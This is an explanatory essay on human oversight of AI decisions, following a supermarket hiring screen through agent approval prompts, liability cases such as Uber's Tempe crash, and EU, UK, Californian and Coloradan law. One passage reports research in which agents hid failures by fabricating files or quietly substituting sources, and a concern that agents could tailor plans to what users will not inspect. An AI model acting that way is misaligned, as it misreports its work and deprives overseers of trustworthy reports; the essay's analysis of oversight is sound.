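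The developer's default, the recruiter's setting and the agent's own behaviour all influenced when a human took part. Yet none of the prompts concerned the ranking, which determined who would get an interview. Permission settings tend to cover technical operations, such as sending a message or deleting a file, because software can easily recognise them. The step that matters most to an applicant may not involve any operation the settings cover.

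Some developers have moved the decision further from the user. In 2026 Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for Claude Code, its programming agent, in which a separate AI classifier determines which actions can go ahead without the user's approval. A user who would otherwise approve every prompt without reading it may well be safer with auto mode. But the developer now sets the classifier's threshold, an upstream choice like the cut-off of 60.

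In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the oversight of agents, but that users currently do almost all of the work. Product interfaces tell people to review, audit and double-check, but give them few ways to do so. The agent determines how its work is presented, and the timing depends on its processing. The recruiter in Leeds has to get four people hired while watching for the agent's mistakes, and each approval prompt gets in the way of the hiring.

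Mitchell and colleagues also worry that an agent able to predict what its user is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly. They cite research in which agents hid failures, for instance by fabricating files or quietly substituting one source for another. This behavior could arise without a developer intending it. If training treats every approval as a sign of success, a tired user's quick approvals will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Their position paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and does not measure it. The paper draws on earlier studies, many about other kinds of automation.

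Their remedies would return more of the choice to developers and deployers. A deployer could specify in advance what the agent may never do without approval. A developer could have the agent finish a whole unit of work before presenting it for review. In Leeds, a person could then approve the ranking once, with all 300 applicants in view, before the agent sent anything. Mitchell and colleagues would also leave approval to someone who does not benefit from the output, which would rule out the recruiter with vacancies to fill.

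A vendor might also try to avoid responsibility by dividing a hiring agent into separate tools for reading, sorting and email, and calling each one procedural. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would assess the linked tools as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. That would bring the agent under the AI Act's oversight duties, though the vendor would still choose where the approval prompts go.

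### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

In US military policy, the organisation that uses the weapons also decides how much humans are involved. The defence department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that Santoro cites, but does not define those levels. In a paper for a 2018 United Nations meeting, the US government explained that "appropriate" was a flexible term because the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

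The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the armed forces field them. That puts human judgement early in the process, where Santoro wants it. But the reviewers work for the department, the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the directive.

In early 2026 Anthropic, which supplied the department with its Claude models, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people in the United States. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk,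 and Anthropic sued in March.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at about the same time. The contract language OpenAI published prohibits its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so where the limit rests on that directive, the department can change the limit by changing the directive.

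Both sides had a reasonable claim to decide. The department answers to an elected president and to Congress, while Anthropic's managers do not, but Anthropic knew more about how its models fail. The AI Act has to divide choices between providers and deployers for much the same reasons, but the department and Anthropic had no equivalent of its Articles 14 and 26. They had to negotiate the division by contract, and the department could also punish Anthropic. The lawsuits were about that punishment, so even a clear ruling would not establish how much human judgement a weapon needs.

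### The person nearest the failure

Whoever decides when to involve a human, the reviewer is usually the easiest person to find after a failure. The reviewer may then be blamed for something they had little control over. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the people inside, and a human who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

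Commentators often apply the term to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The safety driver, an Uber employee at the wheel, was on the loop because their job was to take over if the software failed.

Chiodo and colleagues describe the sequence of events using the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and for about four seconds it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down for most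 of the previous six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

Uber had made most of the choices that shaped those six seconds. It expected the driver to keep both hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, because touching either would switch off the self-driving mode. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without needing any input from the driver. Some months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

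In 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver and that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any form. Their claim is too strong on civil liability, because Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. However, the terms are confidential, and no court ruled on the company's share of the fault.

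The driver had more control than Elish's term suggests, and deserved some blame. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its drivers. The case still fits the idea of a moral crumple zone because the consequences fell unevenly. The driver received a criminal conviction, while nobody was prosecuted for designing a job that required hours of passive monitoring.

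### Reviewers as liability shields

Companies may put humans in the loop partly to have someone else to blame, though Tempe itself might have been an unlucky combination of events. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) gives three reasons for including a human: the product may need one to work, the human may catch errors, or the human may absorb legal liability that would otherwise reach the company. The same person can serve all three purposes, so an outsider cannot easily tell which the company had in mind.

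Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, describes how the shield works in US law. A company tells the customer in its manual to supervise the product at all times, and refers to the manual in its warranty and sales contract. When the software fails and the customer does not catch it in time, the company argues that the customer caused the accident. In a minority of states, an injured person who was even slightly at fault can recover nothing. Most others reduce the compensation according to the person's share of the fault. The contract may also limit what the company owes, and courts usually enforce such limits unless they are grossly unfair or conflict with public policy.

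The carmaker Tesla is Tschider's main example. In its manual, the company told drivers using Autopilot functions to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately. It gave a similar warning about its Full Self-Driving setting, which it said did not make the car autonomous. Tschider discussed four lawsuits over crashes that killed or injured people, and thought they were unlikely to succeed. Tesla did win two jury trials in 2023.

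Tschider considers this unfair because the buyer of an AI product cannot adequately understand the danger. US law sometimes denies compensation to people who understood a danger and voluntarily accepted it, but a buyer who has been warned to stay alert still does not know when the software is likely to fail. The company may not fully understand the danger either, but it can investigate and reduce the risk far more cheaply than a customer can.

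A later case shows that the shield can fail. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida and the driver two-thirds responsible. The driver was using Autopilot and had bent down to look for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. The victims, a couple standing beside a parked car, had never agreed to Tesla's terms. Many people harmed by AI systems are likewise not customers, so contractual limits on liability work less well against them.

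Rejected job applicants are in that position too. They have signed nothing with the vendor, and the law generally holds employers responsible for what their staff do at work, so the recruiter does not shield the supermarket chain from damages in the way Tschider describes. But a recruiter could protect the chain from regulation. Clyde argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions by setting up a human review department, without seriously considering whether to use the technology. Data protection authorities require more than a token review, but a company that expects no inspection has little reason to pay for anything more.

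Neither Tschider nor Clyde shows how often companies add a reviewer to avoid liability. Tschider relies mainly on contracts, manuals and lawsuits, which show how the arrangement benefits the company. The company would benefit in the same way even if it sincerely believed that the customer's supervision made the product safer.

### Easier to blame, harder to explain

Involving reviewers earlier and more often could protect them by giving them real influence over the result. Chiodo and colleagues favour this, but they argue that as a person and a machine work together more, it unavoidably becomes harder to say who was responsible for the result, even though the result becomes easier to explain.

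They model the machine as a program that can pause and ask a human a question. They call a question "real" only if different answers could lead to different results. Stopping the machine does not count, so a recruiter who can only confirm or block rejections answers no real questions. A recruiter who picks a person from a shortlist answers one real question, at the end, and a recruiter who works through an application with the software may answer many.

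Each real question an AI system asks a person reveals something about what the system is doing at that point. Suppose hiring software asks a recruiter whether a three-year gap in employment should count against an applicant, then whether experience in a family shop is relevant, and only then makes a recommendation. An investigator can see from the record which considerations came up and how the recruiter dealt with them, although the software's processing between questions remains opaque.

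But each answer the recruiter gives also changes what the software does next, perhaps including what it asks. If the software finally recommends rejecting a good applicant, the cause might be the recruiter's view of the gap, how heavily the software weighted that view, or a later question that the recruiter's answer triggered. The cause is much easier to trace when the recruiter acts only at the end, because the chain decided to use the software and the recruiter decided to accept its output.

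"Unavoidable" is stronger than the argument supports. The mathematics distinguishes the ways a human can take part, but it does not measure responsibility or explainability. Chiodo and colleagues argue for the trade-off in words. Good records could also weaken the trade-off. An investigator could rerun the software with a different answer about the employment gap and see whether the recommendation changed. That would not settle every case, because a different answer might have led to questions that the recruiter never faced.

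A signature on a rejection shows who approved it, but not whether that person had the time or information to decide otherwise. An organisation can most easily identify who made a decision under the arrangement that gives its reviewer the least influence.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could divide liability even when nobody can trace the exact cause of a failure. They point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. Nobody could show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one responsible employer. Either rule would stop an AI company from escaping liability merely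 because its software and a human reviewer had both contributed to a mistake. But dividing liability would be harder than in the asbestos cases. The employers had exposed workers to the same substance, so a court could measure each one's contribution in years of exposure, whereas there is no obvious unit for comparing a vendor's training data with a recruiter's decision.

### The case for leaving it to organisations

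Organisations have good reason to want discretion over these choices. A rule that required recruiters to spend five minutes on each application would waste time on an applicant for a driving job who has no licence, and five minutes might be far too short for a hospital choosing a surgeon. A ship's crew defending against a dozen missiles cannot take as long to review targets as officers planning a strike for next week. A legislature that fixed one level of human involvement for all these cases would get most of them wrong. The AI Act's reference to "context of use", the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" and Davidovic's view that whether a human confirms a system's decisions should depend on whether this makes the system work better all reflect this.

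Having a named person at the end of the process also has some value. Without one, the supermarket chain may apologize to a rejected applicant but blame the vendor, which then blames the data. Chiodo and colleagues accept that a human who approves the output can close this kind of gap in responsibility. The applicant has someone to question, and a recruiter who knows they may be questioned has a reason to look at the application. The Tempe driver's conviction may have made other safety drivers put their phones away.

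Neither point justifies the way these arrangements often distribute blame. A recruiter can be answerable for a decision, in the sense of having to explain it, without being penalised for the staffing levels and the software. The need for discretion is a reason to let the chain set its own caseload, but not to excuse the person who set it. The AI Act partly addresses this by placing its duties on providers and deployers, so a recruiter's lack of adequate training is evidence against the chain. The chain could go further by naming who is responsible for each of the other choices in the table, so that the recruiter answers for the judgement about the applicant with 57 and the recruitment manager answers for the 20 seconds.

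## What can courts and regulators in the EU and UK enforce?

Suppose the recruiter spends 20 seconds on the applicant with 57 before confirming the rejection, and the applicant finds out. Whether anyone can make the supermarket chain do better depends on which rule it has broken, and where. Courts have already enforced human-in-the-loop requirements in parts of data protection law, but they cannot enforce official guidance. The EU's most detailed rule on human oversight has not been tested because it does not apply until December 2027.

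### Guidance that carries no penalty

In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which called for human oversight of AI systems and described three forms of it. A person could be able to intervene in every decision, although the group thought this was often neither possible nor desirable. A person could intervene during design and then monitor the system in use. Or a person could stay in charge of the system's activity as a whole, including whether to use it in a given situation. The group asked for more testing and stricter governance where people could exercise less oversight.

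A company that ignored the expert group's guidelines broke no law. In *Human Control over Automation* (2020), Koulu classed such guidelines as soft law, which can shape policy but cannot be directly enforced. Koulu added that soft law may later supply the ideas for binding law, as happened here. Article 14 of the AI Act made human oversight a duty, and the Act's preamble refers to the expert group's principles. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Schwemer and Koivisto treat oversight as both a rule in the Act and a principle for interpreting it.

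The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) is advice for civil servants. It recommends that departments keep people in control at the points that matter most, have a person check high-risk decisions, and provide ways to step in or have a result reviewed, according to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). Crick declares a role as chief scientific adviser to the department responsible for the Playbook. A government department that disregards the Playbook may be questioned in Parliament but faces no fine, and the Playbook gives the public no right to a human reviewer.

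Campaigners can still assess AI tools against the Playbook. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) assesses two Home Office tools, one that summarises asylum interviews and one that searches policy documents, against the Playbook's principles, including "meaningful human control at the right stage". It then assesses the tools separately under human rights, public, data protection and equality law, because failing the Playbook's principles does not by itself make a tool unlawful. English courts sometimes hold public bodies to their own published policies, but a claimant would have to persuade a judge that the Playbook's general advice is such a policy.

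### How a clicking recruiter could defeat Article 22

The GDPR is binding, and a company that breaches Article 22 risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the article applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example of a significant effect.

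Even then, a company may automate the decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also disclose meaningful information about the logic involved.

All of these protections depend on the word "solely". Read literally, it excludes any decision in which a person took part. If a recruiter clicks "confirm" on 9,500 rejections without opening an application, the chain could argue that a human made every decision and that Article 22 does not apply. The applicants would then lose their right under the article to contest the result, and the chain would avoid the legal duties that come with an automated process while still running one.

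In their 2018 guidance, the EU's data protection authorities called for meaningful oversight to prevent companies from relying on token reviewers. In their view, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guidance, a company that routinely applies a computer's results without anyone having real influence over them is still making solely automated decisions. But judges had to decide whether a company with a token reviewer could still win in court.

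### The Amsterdam ruling on Uber's reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's decisions to close the accounts of several drivers from Britain and Portugal, whom it accused of fraud, were solely automated. Uber's software had flagged the drivers' activity, but the company said members of its risk team had examined the cases before it closed the accounts. A lower court had accepted this in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

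The appeal court reversed that finding because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decisions, and Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated and ordered Uber to explain to the drivers how it had reached them. When Uber did not fully comply, a court ordered it in October 2023 to pay €584,000 in penalties.

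This case is the clearest evidence that courts can enforce a requirement for real human involvement. Uber had to show what its reviewers contributed, and its vague account counted against it. The drivers did not have to prove that the reviewers had been careless, which would have been very hard from outside the company. Under the same approach, the supermarket chain would need more than a log with the recruiter's name beside each rejection.

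The ruling has limits. The drivers had a trade union and a data rights group behind them, while most rejected job applicants have neither. The order gave the drivers an explanation but did not restore their accounts. A Dutch appeal court cannot bind judges in other EU countries, although its reasoning may persuade them.

### When the score is the decision

Besides using a token reviewer, companies can try to get around Article 22 by having one company produce a score and another act on it. The company that produces the score can say that its customers make the decisions, while the customers say that they cannot explain the score. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023.

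A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score and asked it to delete entries they believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but treated the details as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The German court hearing the case observed that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

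The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, only the lender would have a duty to explain the score, and it would lack the information SCHUFA has. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

The hiring screen's vendor could be in SCHUFA's position. If the chain almost always rejects applicants who score below 60, an applicant could argue that the vendor made an automated decision by producing the score of 57, even though a recruiter approved the rejection. But the judges did not say how heavily a customer must rely on a score, so it is unclear whether that argument would succeed if the recruiter overruled the screen in one case out of ten.

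A later ruling makes the right to an explanation more useful. In February 2025, Rijo reports, the Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit that claim to an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer. In May 2025, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

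### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority also used Article 22 to fine Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The fine was partly for failing to tell drivers enough about its automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority found that the software had also permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low.

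Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber denied ever automating permanent removals and called the fine disproportionate, saying that in 2021, 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, but companies often get such fines reduced or overturned after years of appeals.

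CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the original complaint, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". The case therefore does not show that regulators will punish a token human review. Another company could respond to the fine by hiring people to approve decisions without examining them, though the earlier Amsterdam ruling makes this risky. The penalty also came about six years after the drivers first complained in 2020, and Uber had stopped the practices by then.

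### What the AI Act will add

Article 22 is mainly about whether a human took part. Article 14 of the AI Act deals with what the human needs in order to oversee a high-risk system. Under its fourth paragraph, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the reviewer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
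- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

A recruiter can have all of these abilities without using any. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that a regulator can see whether a company assigned and trained somebody, but that this is poor evidence of whether the person could overturn a result in practice. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the observation is sound. If a recruiter confirms 400 rejections in a row, the screen may have been right every time, or the recruiter may have stopped reading. In a Verfassungsblog article, Schwemer and Koivisto object that Article 14 presumes almost superhuman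 abilities in overseers.

Inspectors will find it easier to check compliance with Article 14(5), which requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric match. The Act requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each match, so an inspector can look for two names. Both people may still approve a bad match carelessly, but the deployer cannot claim a second check that the log does not record.

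Providers and deployers that breach their duties under the Act face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small businesses. Each EU country decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a benefits agency might not be fined for a breach that a bank could be fined for.

Nobody has yet had to comply with Article 14. The duties for the Act's list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but as Bauer notes, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities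 must comply by August 2030. The chain might therefore keep using a screen it bought in 2026, and neither company would ever owe the oversight duties for it.

Courts can already use the GDPR to test whether a human backup is real, as the Amsterdam court did when it examined Uber's reviewers. Bauer overlooks this in concluding that only contracts can settle the question until late 2027. But the law on compensation has a gap. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people to prove in court that AI had harmed them. A revised product liability directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, will help people if defective software injures them or damages their property, but not if they have only lost the chance of a job.

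### The UK now permits what the EU restricts

The supermarket chain needs an exception before it can let software reject applicants by itself in the EU, but in the UK it now needs only safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

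Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant automated decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

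*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that human review has two roles in this law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and if the decision is, the organisation must provide human review.

The UK has loosened its restriction on automated decisions but strengthened the definition by writing "meaningful" human involvement into the law. The EU's authorities had to read that word into Article 22 through guidance. A British employer also has less to gain from a token reviewer, because it can often automate the decision openly. But a token reviewer would still spare it from telling applicants about the automation and letting them challenge the decision.

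Employers do not yet have final guidance on the new articles. The ICO published a draft in March 2026. According to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO expects a person to be able to influence a hiring decision before it takes effect and to have the authority to change it. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice, and *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it asked for evidence on AI agents to inform the code. The new articles already apply to employers, but they do not cover decisions made before February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*), so cases have had little time to reach a court.

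Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wants much stronger rules. Its report of 14 September 2026, quoted by Crick, says the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. A reviewer, it says, should be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also criticises the freedom of powerful developers to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

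The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law and an independent regulator. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them, and everyone in the supply chain would have to take precautions suited to their role (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee can only recommend these measures. The government had two months to respond, and the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

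### A duty to ask about the machine

The safeguards in Article 22C do not cover a decision in which a human was meaningfully involved, however much the AI influenced it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the rule from *Tameside*, a House of Lords case in the 1977 law reports, can fill part of this gap when the decision-maker is a public authority.

A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped a plan to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. It had little time to choose pupils for the grammar schools, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the education secretary had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information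 needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so his order was unlawful.

Huq applies the same reasoning to software. Suppose a council official decides which families get emergency housing by reading each file, but gives a lot of weight to a risk score. Huq's argument implies that, besides knowing the family's circumstances, the council should also have made reasonable inquiries into whether the tool suits this decision and how reliable it is. The more the council relies on the score, the more it needs to know. Officials cannot learn this from the file alone, so the duty would also apply earlier, when the tool is tested and bought.

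The courts demand little inquiry from public authorities. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that public authorities decide for themselves how far to inquire. A judge can intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because when officials rely heavily on a system, information about it may become central to a rational decision. On that reasoning, a council that knew nothing about its tool would fail the standard, but one that had commissioned a single limited test might well meet it.

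Huq argues for how courts should apply the duty, and a related judgment makes the argument more plausible. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. The force argued that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The judges rejected this defence, partly because people also make mistakes when identifying faces. They held that the force had breached its equality duty by never properly investigating whether the software was biased by race or sex, and that the manufacturer's refusal to share its training data did not excuse this.

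Officials may also break the law by following a tool too rigidly, which public lawyers call fettering a discretion. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives the example of an official who has several options but considers only yes or no because an algorithm recommends one or the other. Someone who wins on any of these grounds usually gets a new decision, which may be the same as the old one. Claimants must normally bring a claim within three months, and they cannot use these public law rules against a private business such as a supermarket.

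### What the applicant with 57 could enforce

The outcome for the applicant depends on what the recruiter did. The table covers cases where no exception to the EU rule applies and the screening uses no especially sensitive data.

| What the recruiter did | In the EU | In the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the software sent the rejection | Article 22 prohibits the decision | The chain may automate it but owes the Article 22C safeguards |
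| Clicked "confirm" without reading | Probably prohibited too, on the Amsterdam court's approach | The same safeguards apply, if the involvement was not meaningful |
| Read the application but almost always followed the score | Producing the score may itself be a prohibited decision under *SCHUFA* | Unclear, since UK courts may consider *SCHUFA* but need not follow it |
| Weighed everything and was ready to overrule the score | Article 22 does not apply | Article 22C does not apply |

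The "no teeth" criticism is therefore wrong about the scope of EU law, which a company cannot escape merely by naming a reviewer. It is more convincing as a claim that companies are unlikely to be caught. Uber's drivers knew that they had lost their accounts and could compare experiences, whereas the applicant with 57 receives a polite email and may never learn that there was a score. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (June 2026) reported that critics had threatened legal action against the ICO, accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints. The chain's records could show that the recruiter spent 20 seconds on the application, but the applicant cannot see them, and a regulator will check them only if it has a reason to.

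## How can a law tell a real review from a signature?

Suppose two recruiters at the supermarket chain each confirm the rejection of an applicant who scored 57. One reads the application, thinks about the applicant's years in a family shop, and concludes that the screen is right. The other just clicks "confirm". In both cases, the chain's system stores a name, a time and an approval. A regulator can tell from this entry that somebody approved the rejection, but not whether they considered the application.

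*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. The paper notes that a high rate of unchanged approvals does not by itself show that oversight is fictional. California and Colorado have recently tried three ways of getting better evidence.

### California's three-part test

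From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules on automated decisions impose duties on businesses when software replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making on matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, software does this when a business relies on its output for such a decision and no person is properly involved. To count as involved, a reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it alongside whatever else bears on the case, and have the power to decide differently as a result.

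The supermarket chain could prepare evidence for two of these parts before anyone applies. A training certificate would help show that recruiters can interpret a score, and a job description would show that they are allowed to overrule it. The analysis is harder to prove because recruiters have to repeat it for each applicant, and it may leave no record except the approval.

A business whose reviewer passes the test owes none of the duties that the rules attach to automated decision-making technology. National Law Review gives the example of a credit scoring system, which counts as this technology when it influences important lending outcomes "without real human review".

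Those duties require a business to tell people, before collecting the personal information it plans to process, how the software works, what role any human plays, and how to opt out. On request, the business must explain how the software produced its output and how the business used that output. It must also offer either an alternative process for people who opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It need not offer either for a hiring tool that it uses solely to assess ability to do the job and that works without unlawful discrimination. The chain's screen, which predicts who will stay for a year, would probably not qualify for this exemption.

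The exemption gives businesses a good reason to pay for real review, but also a reason to pay for something that resembles it. Reading the chain's 9,500 rejected applications properly would take almost 800 hours, while clicking through them at 20 seconds each would take 53. If nobody checks, the chain gets the exemption either way. The EU's restriction on "solely" automated decisions creates a similar incentive, and California's more detailed test reduces it only if someone asks for evidence of the analysis. Applicants are unlikely to ask, because a chain that considers itself exempt doesn't notify them about the software.

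### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, covers more software and places more of the burden of proof on the employer. It applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring people, ranking them or constraining the choice. The word "constraining" suggests that the law covers applicants whom the screen removes before the recruiter sees them, even if the recruiter chooses freely among the rest.

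Colorado asked the public to choose between two tests for when a factor is small enough to count as trivial, according to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a summary of the August draft by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, described both tests in its comments. Under the first, a factor is trivial only if its impact is trifling or incidental, and it does not become trivial just because other factors mattered more. Under the second, an output could be trivial if independent factors played a significantly larger role. AFSA preferred the second because the first would cover nearly every model output involved in a credit decision. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, also asked for a higher threshold and cited California's as a comparison.

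The Colorado attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the provision on employers who review a software-generated rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person. If they review it "before or during the decision-making process", the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. A recruiter who has seen the 57 can therefore no longer settle the matter by saying they made up their own mind.

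The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. That evidence includes whether the person:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the software's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the software's output can also help.

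In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager hires the person at the top of a ranked list without looking at anything else.

In the example, the employer proves that the manager did independent work, but not that the score had no effect. A manager who sees a score of 90 before an interview may ask easier questions and still believe that the decision was based on the interview. Records cannot show this effect, though experiments on reviewers can. An employer could avoid the problem by hiding the score until the manager has recorded a decision. The presumption might then not arise, since nobody would have reviewed the output before or during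 the decision.

The supermarket chain would struggle to meet this rule. Its recruiter saw the 57, spent 20 seconds on the application and agreed with the screen. The chain could show that the recruiter had authority and perhaps expertise, but not that the recruiter analyzed the application independently or spent enough time on it. The Amsterdam court similarly held Uber's vague account of its reviewers against the company. But the drivers had to go to court to get that result, whereas Colorado's presumption applies from the start.

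A successful rebuttal, like passing California's test, takes the software outside the law for that decision. But the employer has to give notice before using covered software, when it cannot yet know whether each manager will review each candidate properly. A cautious employer would therefore tell everyone about the software, so applicants would at least learn that there was a score.

### A second review after the rejection

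Colorado also gives rejected people a right to request "meaningful human review" afterwards. The statute defines this as a review by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, consider the available, relevant primary evidence, and have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and main factors. The reviewer must also be someone who "does not default to the system output". This nearly bans rubber-stamping, but it describes a habit, which no one can verify from a single case file.

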